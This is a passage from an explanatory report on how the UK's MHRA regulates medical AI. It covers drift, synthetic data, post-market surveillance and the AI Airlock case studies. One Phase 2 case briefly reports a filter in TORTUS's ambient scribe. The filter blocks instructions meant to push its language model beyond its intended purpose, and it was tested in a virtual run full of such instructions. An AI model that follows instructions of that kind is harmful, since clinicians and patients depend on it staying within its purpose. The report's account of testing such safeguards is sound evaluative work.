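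The remedies also differ. If only the number of cases has changed, adjusting the level of risk at which the model gives an alert may be enough. With concept drift, the manufacturer has to recalibrate or update the model itself. The inputs can also change, which Rotalinti and colleagues call "covariate drift". They cite a breast-screening system that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI had not changed.

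These causes are often hard to tell apart. A model that predicts sepsis may prompt doctors to treat patients earlier, which changes the patients' measurements, the tests doctors order and how both relate to the outcome. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend judging drift by its speed, size, cause and likely harm. They do not set a general threshold for acceptable drift, because a small fall in sensitivity may matter greatly for emergency triage and little elsewhere.

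The article presents the consensus of an expert group that the MHRA convened with money from the Pioneer Fund. It gives regulators a common vocabulary, but not the tested method promised in the roadmap for identifying a significant change. Detecting such changes reliably is still an open problem when true diagnoses arrive late or not at all.

Drift also affects synthetic data, because a synthetic dataset reflects the period its source records cover. According to HDR UK, which runs a catalogue of health datasets, a version of the COVID-19 dataset drew on GP records up to April 2021. A model could do well on that version and still fail on patients with later variants.

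### Privacy, inherited bias and circular tests

Synthetic records can still reveal information about real people. Tucker and colleagues found that between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent of synthetic records were identical to a real patient's. An exact match does not necessarily identify anyone, because many healthy people with few recorded measurements have similar records. Patients with rare diseases are at greater risk of being identified. The researchers considered the overall risk low and proposed that data owners find and remove risky records before release.

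The MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank at the University of Cambridge, later convened an expert group on using synthetic data to develop medical AI. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports its conclusions. The group preferred to protect privacy by restricting who can use the data. It advised against blurring or suppressing details, because this makes the data less faithful. CPRD already restricts access by requiring a data sharing agreement for its synthetic datasets. This is sensible, but developers still have to apply for access, which removes part of the original appeal of synthetic data.

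A generator can also copy the biases of its source. If GPs recorded too little about some group, the artificial patients will have the same gaps. Unlike many other generators, a Bayesian network is open to inspection, which can reveal some problems. Tucker and colleagues noticed, for example, that theirs linked impotence to region but had no clear link between blood pressure and its treatment. BayesBoost generates extra patients from the neglected group, but if the real data contain only 50 such patients, 5,000 artificial ones add no new facts about them. Reich and colleagues therefore ask manufacturers to check such additions against real data and expert judgement where they can.

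The most serious objection to synthetic data is circularity. A generator reproduces only the patterns it has captured, and a model trained and tested on data from the same generator can score well by learning the generator's mistakes. Reich and colleagues therefore ask manufacturers how independent their test data are of their training data. They regard unseen real data as the gold standard for validation before sale, though a regulator might accept a synthetic test set if there are good reasons for using one. In most cases synthetic data should supplement real evidence, and manufacturers should generally rely on them less as the risk of the device rises.

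A regulator could still use synthetic data to compare several models on the same artificial patients, or to test how a model handles dangerous cases that hardly appear in real records. A failure on such cases would be a good reason to investigate, even if a pass proved little.

The group's report is the closest thing to the regulatory pathway that the Lab had promised, but the Pioneer Fund, not the Lab, paid £750,387 for the project that produced it. The report is not official MHRA guidance and consists largely of questions for manufacturers to answer.

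### Can one AI check another?

The AI Airlock pilot examined the problem of circularity in practice with Philips, the medical technology company. Philips was developing AutoImpression, which uses a large language model to write the "impression", the short summary of findings in a radiology report. Testing such a product requires reports on many kinds of patients and diseases. Philips had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports based on real ones from a Boston hospital. The model kept the structure of each real report but changed the findings.

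A language model then wrote impressions for real and synthetic reports. A second model, acting as judge, scored each impression from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and "groundedness", meaning how closely it stuck to the report's contents. Two radiologists reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions and recorded whether they agreed with the judge's scores, giving 140 verdicts on each quality.

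| Quality | Radiologists agreed with the AI judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

The radiologists thus rejected one accuracy score in four. The judge tended to give high marks, often 9. It also favoured impressions that recommended further action, even when inappropriate, such as surgery that radiologists would not normally recommend. Philips planted errors in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, including swaps of left and right, to test whether the judge would detect them. The published case study does not report how many it detected.

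The human check also had weaknesses. In a separate exercise, two radiologists compared 20 synthetic reports with their originals. One could not tell which were real, which suggests the text was realistic. But the radiologists' scores showed no significant agreement on any question, which makes it hard to tell how good an AI judge is by comparing it with them. They tended to give opposite marks for the professionalism of the language in the real reports. The MHRA suggested that the sample was too small or that the radiologists had too little training in the scoring system.

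The MHRA concluded that a language model judging another's output might reinforce errors instead of catching them, and called for independent validation standards. The expert group's report does not provide these standards, because it covers data in tables, not free text or images.

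## How can the MHRA find faults in medical AI after it is in use?

Tests before sale miss some faults, so the MHRA also relies on reports about devices in use. Manufacturers report incidents through an online system called MORE. Patients and health professionals can use the Yellow Card scheme, which also covers medicines. Both systems depend on somebody noticing that a device contributed to harm, which is often difficult with software.

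When a hip implant breaks, the patient is in pain and the surgeon can see why. Faulty software is harder to notice because it usually does harm indirectly, through a decision that somebody makes with its help. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays misses a small tumour, and a busy radiologist agrees with it. Eight months later, another scan finds the cancer, which has spread, and the notes record a late diagnosis. The doctors may never look back at the first X-ray, and if they do, they may blame the radiologist, so nobody sends a report about the software.

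More than two years after noting a shortage of software reports in its roadmap, the MHRA was still receiving few reports about AI. It held a workshop on the subject in March 2025. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants suggested that the devices might be working well, but also that clinicians might not know they can send a Yellow Card about AI, and that manufacturers might fear a report would look like an admission of fault. Some participants had heard of errors involving AI in the NHS, but only anecdotally. The low number of reports is therefore not reassuring, because harm that nobody recognises would also go unreported.

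### Yellow Card reform and the search for signals

The Lab paid for a project to improve how the MHRA finds these faults. NHS England said that the MHRA would transform the Yellow Card system and introduce a requirement to report all types of incident, including those involving software and AI. The agency would also research new AI techniques for "signal detection", which means searching many reports for patterns that suggest a safety problem.

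A common method of signal detection compares proportions. Suppose the MHRA has 40 reports about one X-ray program, of which 12 (30 per cent) concern missed findings, and 2,000 reports about other imaging software, of which 100 (5 per cent) do. Missed findings are six times as common in the reports about the X-ray program, so it needs investigating. AI might improve on this method, for example by grouping reports that describe the same fault in different words, but it cannot find patterns in faults that nobody reports. If the MHRA had only three reports about the program and one concerned a missed finding, the ratio would be slightly higher than six but could easily be due to chance.

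Work package 4 of the Change Programme covered similar ground with its review of how the MHRA detects safety problems. NHS England described the plans for the Lab's project but not its results, so it is unclear what the project built. It did not solve under-reporting, since the MHRA said in its October 2025 report on the AI Airlock pilot that manufacturers and users did not use MORE and Yellow Card enough. Reporting might have been worse without the project, but nobody has published evidence of that.

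### The AI Airlock pilot

The Lab gave £1 million for AI Airlock, in which the MHRA worked with a few companies to study problems before they caused harm. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's partners were DHSC, the Lab and Team AB, a group of UK approved bodies. The Lab also provided expertise and contacts within the health service.

About 40 developers applied during a two-week call in autumn 2024, and roughly three-quarters were companies with 50 employees or fewer. The MHRA looked for new products that could benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and were ready for testing. Applicants who wanted to test a product rather than just discuss it needed their own data and test environment. The agency shortlisted nine and chose five. Being chosen did not mean the MHRA had approved the product.

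The MHRA announced all five technologies, but its final report has only four case studies. One company went into administration, a form of insolvency, and withdrew. The MHRA did not name the company, but the only announced company without a case study is Lenus Health, whose software predicts hospital admissions for people with chronic lung disease.

The remaining companies joined in November 2024 and had about four months to plan and run their tests. They could use workshops, a virtual environment or a real hospital, where the AI's output did not affect patients' care. Philips used the pilot to study synthetic radiology reports. The other three cases are more about what can go wrong once a product is in use.

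AutoMedica makes SmartGuideline, which uses national guidelines to answer doctors' questions. The program finds relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer based on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In the main test, reviewers found no hallucinations (plausible but false or unsupported statements) in 436 answers, compared with 23 in 436 from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model. An earlier version had not hallucinated either, but it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions, partly because its strict safety rules made it sensitive to small changes in wording. The later version failed to answer only five.

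A perfect test score doesn't rule out hallucinations. If SmartGuideline hallucinated on average once in every 200 answers, it would have an 11 per cent chance of answering 436 questions without hallucinating. The MHRA therefore warned that hallucinations may be rare in tests before sale, and said that future guidance should stress surveillance after sale.

OncoFlow prepares breast cancer cases for the meetings where specialists choose treatments. The company used 12,000 reports from Barts Health NHS Trust to develop and test several models. Language models extracted clinical details with up to 90 per cent accuracy, while older rule-based software did much worse. But 3.4 per cent of outputs contained hallucinations, and the model sometimes overgeneralised where the guidelines had gaps. Twelve of the 16 clinicians the company asked said an explanation of the AI's reasoning was extremely important.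 An explanation can help clinicians catch mistakes, but only if they still read it critically.

### What a monitoring dashboard can and cannot reveal

Newton's Tree, the monitoring company run by Haris Shuaib, tested a way to detect such problems early. Its dashboard, FAMOS, tracks three signals while an AI product is in use, though each can be misleading. Hospitals can see data on all the AI products they use, and manufacturers can see anonymised data on their own products at every site.

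**Model outputs.** The dashboard tracks the AI's outputs over time, such as the share of X-rays it flags for pneumonia. If this rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the model may be raising more false alarms, or more people may have pneumonia because it is winter. Staff can filter the data by condition, but this does not always reveal the cause. The share can also stay the same when there is a fault, for example if the model misses more cases in women but raises more false alarms in men. Workshop participants had a similar concern because the dashboard did not include demographic data.

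**Agreement between clinicians and the AI** is a signal meant to reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without thinking. If the AI is right about 90 of every 100 X-rays, a radiologist who makes no mistakes agrees with it 90 times, and one who accepts everything agrees 100 times. A rise in agreement could therefore be a warning, but agreement would also rise if an update made the AI right 98 times out of 100. Agreement also includes cases where the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake.

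**Input quality.** The dashboard groups incoming images and picks out unusual ones. In the pilot, most of these had seemingly harmless causes, such as jewellery, the patient's position or the direction of the X-ray. The images from Glasgow formed four clusters, probably because they came from four hospital sites. The AI can still read an unusual image correctly, and it can misread one that looks normal.

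Newton's Tree installed the dashboard at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, where it monitored chest X-ray programs made by Qure.ai and Annalise. The company planned to use existing X-rays from nearly 3,000 patients. Clinicians reviewed 180 reports at the two sites. The researchers gave each site a similar mix of patients and of normal and abnormal X-rays, but the readers and their working conditions differed.

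| | Leeds | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Three radiographers with over ten years' experience each, and one trainee radiologist | Four trainee radiologists |
| Working hours | 9am to 5pm | Irregular, including nights and early mornings |
| Agreement with the AI over time | Fairly stable | Rose |

The MHRA said in its summary that the pilot had found "a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital site, but the case study said only that the results "may suggest" automation bias. The more cautious wording is right, because the analysis was not finished and one of the four Glasgow readers could have caused much of the trend. Even if the trend is real, the comparison cannot separate inexperience from tiredness, because the Glasgow readers were both less experienced and working at worse hours.

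The test showed that a dashboard can collect this information from two hospitals and display it with little delay, but it did not cover whether anyone would act on a warning in time to prevent harm.

### Who should act on a warning?

Participants at the March 2025 workshop, which the PHG Foundation ran for the MHRA, agreed that the dashboard can point to a possible hazard but cannot show whether an error has occurred. Somebody has to investigate, so the hospital and the manufacturer need to know in advance who will.

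They also need to know how large a change should trigger an investigation. One suggestion was to investigate any deviation of 5 per cent from an agreed standard. Another was to set a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, as long as the higher one still left time to prevent harm. Very low thresholds can cause false alarms and prompt too many updates, and participants cited evidence that updating a model too often can itself make drift worse. Participants preferred that hospitals set their own thresholds rather than follow a single national figure.

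The manufacturer is ultimately responsible for surveillance, but it cannot easily see how hospital staff use the device. Participants therefore suggested that hospital managers could deal with signs that staff agree with the AI too readily, and that the Care Quality Commission might handle concerns about standards of care. Clinicians could report any concern through Yellow Card. This division of work is sensible, but it requires cooperation that is often lacking. Manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage enough.

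### What the 2025 law requires

New regulations on the surveillance of medical devices in use came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, according to iatroX's *AI Airlock, MHRA & clinicians*, an article on a company's website. Manufacturers have to monitor their devices, report incidents and trends, keep their assessment of the benefits and risks up to date, and take corrective action. For diagnostic devices, a wrong result counts as an incident.

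Some workshop participants feared that reporting every wrong result would overwhelm the system. A program that reads 100,000 X-rays a year with 98 per cent accuracy makes 2,000 mistakes. The MHRA said that a large number of reports does not remove the legal duty to report, but that it can arrange tailored reporting for manufacturers with many incidents. Under-reporting seems at least as likely, because a manufacturer can report a wrong result only if it learns of the mistake. If the program misses a tumour, the manufacturer may not find out until the hospital tells it months later.

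The rules also suit sudden faults better than gradual ones. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) acknowledged that the rules assume changes in performance are distinct and detectable, whereas some AI systems change continuously. Manufacturers still lack clear guidance on what to monitor, how often, and which changes matter.

The surveillance duties fall on manufacturers, not hospitals, though the MHRA encourages clinicians to report concerns. NHS England sets standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 makes these standards compulsory, but there are no specified powers to enforce them. A hospital that never checks how its staff use an AI product may therefore face no penalty under the standards.

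### The second phase and NHS England's summariser

The sandbox continued after the Lab's grant ended, with support from DHSC and the government's Regulatory Innovation Office. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA chose seven of the 51 applicants. Three tested their products, and the other four only took part in workshops.

Two of the cases show why surveillance is necessary and difficult. TORTUS, which makes an ambient scribe, had a filter to block instructions that would take its language model beyond its intended purpose. The filter worked well in a virtual test full of such instructions, but had no significant effect in real use because doctors rarely wrote any. Eye2Gene predicts which gene is causing a patient's eye disease. Genetic tests are inconclusive for over 40 per cent of these patients, so often nobody can tell whether the software was right.

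The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes NHS England's account of testing a language-model tool that summarises the notes from a patient's hospital stay. NHS England wanted to find out whether a predetermined change control plan could govern updates to such a tool, and whether monitoring would detect the effects. The team used synthetic notes and had another language model score the summaries for qualities such as completeness and readability.

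The team first replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, apparently because the new model packed in more information. NHS England concluded that its measures could detect the change but that people still had to judge whether it was an improvement. It had said beforehand that no measure should become significantly worse. The new model failed that standard on readability, so a strict plan would have blocked the update.

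Small changes to the tool's instructions also affected its summaries. They were more complete when the model was told it was a senior consultant, and more readable when it was told it was an administrative assistant. An edit of a few lines may therefore need testing, just as a new model does.

The test of drift was less successful. The team added an invented "disease X" to the second half of four weeks of notes, and the scores did not change. The model may have inferred enough about the disease from context to keep writing good summaries, so there was no fault to find. Or the summaries may have got worse, but the model scoring them also had no information about the disease and missed the problem. The published results do not show which explanation is right. Completeness scores fell only when the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes. NHS England admitted that this was a forced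 example, since the model had less information to work with. It concluded that monitoring the input and getting quick feedback from users would work better.

Completeness scores also varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times, so a small decline in real use could easily go unnoticed.

NHS England did not complete its planned test of over-reliance. A related project tracked how much clinicians edited each summary before accepting it. Fewer edits could mean that the summaries had improved or that clinicians had stopped checking them. Newton's Tree faced the same ambiguity with agreement rates.

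The draft legislation on change control plans covers only products that an approved body assesses. NHS England intended to place the summariser in class I, so the plan would have no formal status under those rules, though it could still be good practice.

### From case studies to guidance

AI Airlock is better at finding regulatory problems than at showing that solutions work. The samples were small, and the candidates ran their own tests, even when they had a commercial interest in the result, as Newton's Tree did. In the pilot, the MHRA did not see the datasets or review the companies' technical files. The Phase 2 programme report calls NHS England's work "real-world" testing only because the MHRA defines that term to include synthetic data, and no clinician used the summariser under pressure in those tests.

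Independent evaluators mainly studied how the programme ran. The University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people about the pilot and found that participants valued the collaboration but wanted more time. Woodnewton, a research agency, reported strong satisfaction with Phase 2. The most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn the lessons into clear guidance. The pilot produced 40 recommendations, including calls for guidance on continuous monitoring and on setting thresholds. Phase 2 produced 31 more, which again included calls for the MHRA to consider guidance on surveillance and stronger incident reporting. The reports from both phases are not formal guidance, so manufacturers do not have to follow them.

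The programme now has more time and money to produce that guidance. In April 2026 the MHRA announced that DHSC would provide £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in total, compared with the Lab's original £1 million. Phase 3 opened that October with a focus on surveillance. It accepts applications from academics as well as manufacturers, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. A separate AI Airlock for mental health, run with NICE, followed on 23 November.

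Technical experts in Phase 2 recommended tests lasting 6 to 12 months. That would be long enough to follow a warning from the dashboard to the hospital and see whether anyone acts on it.
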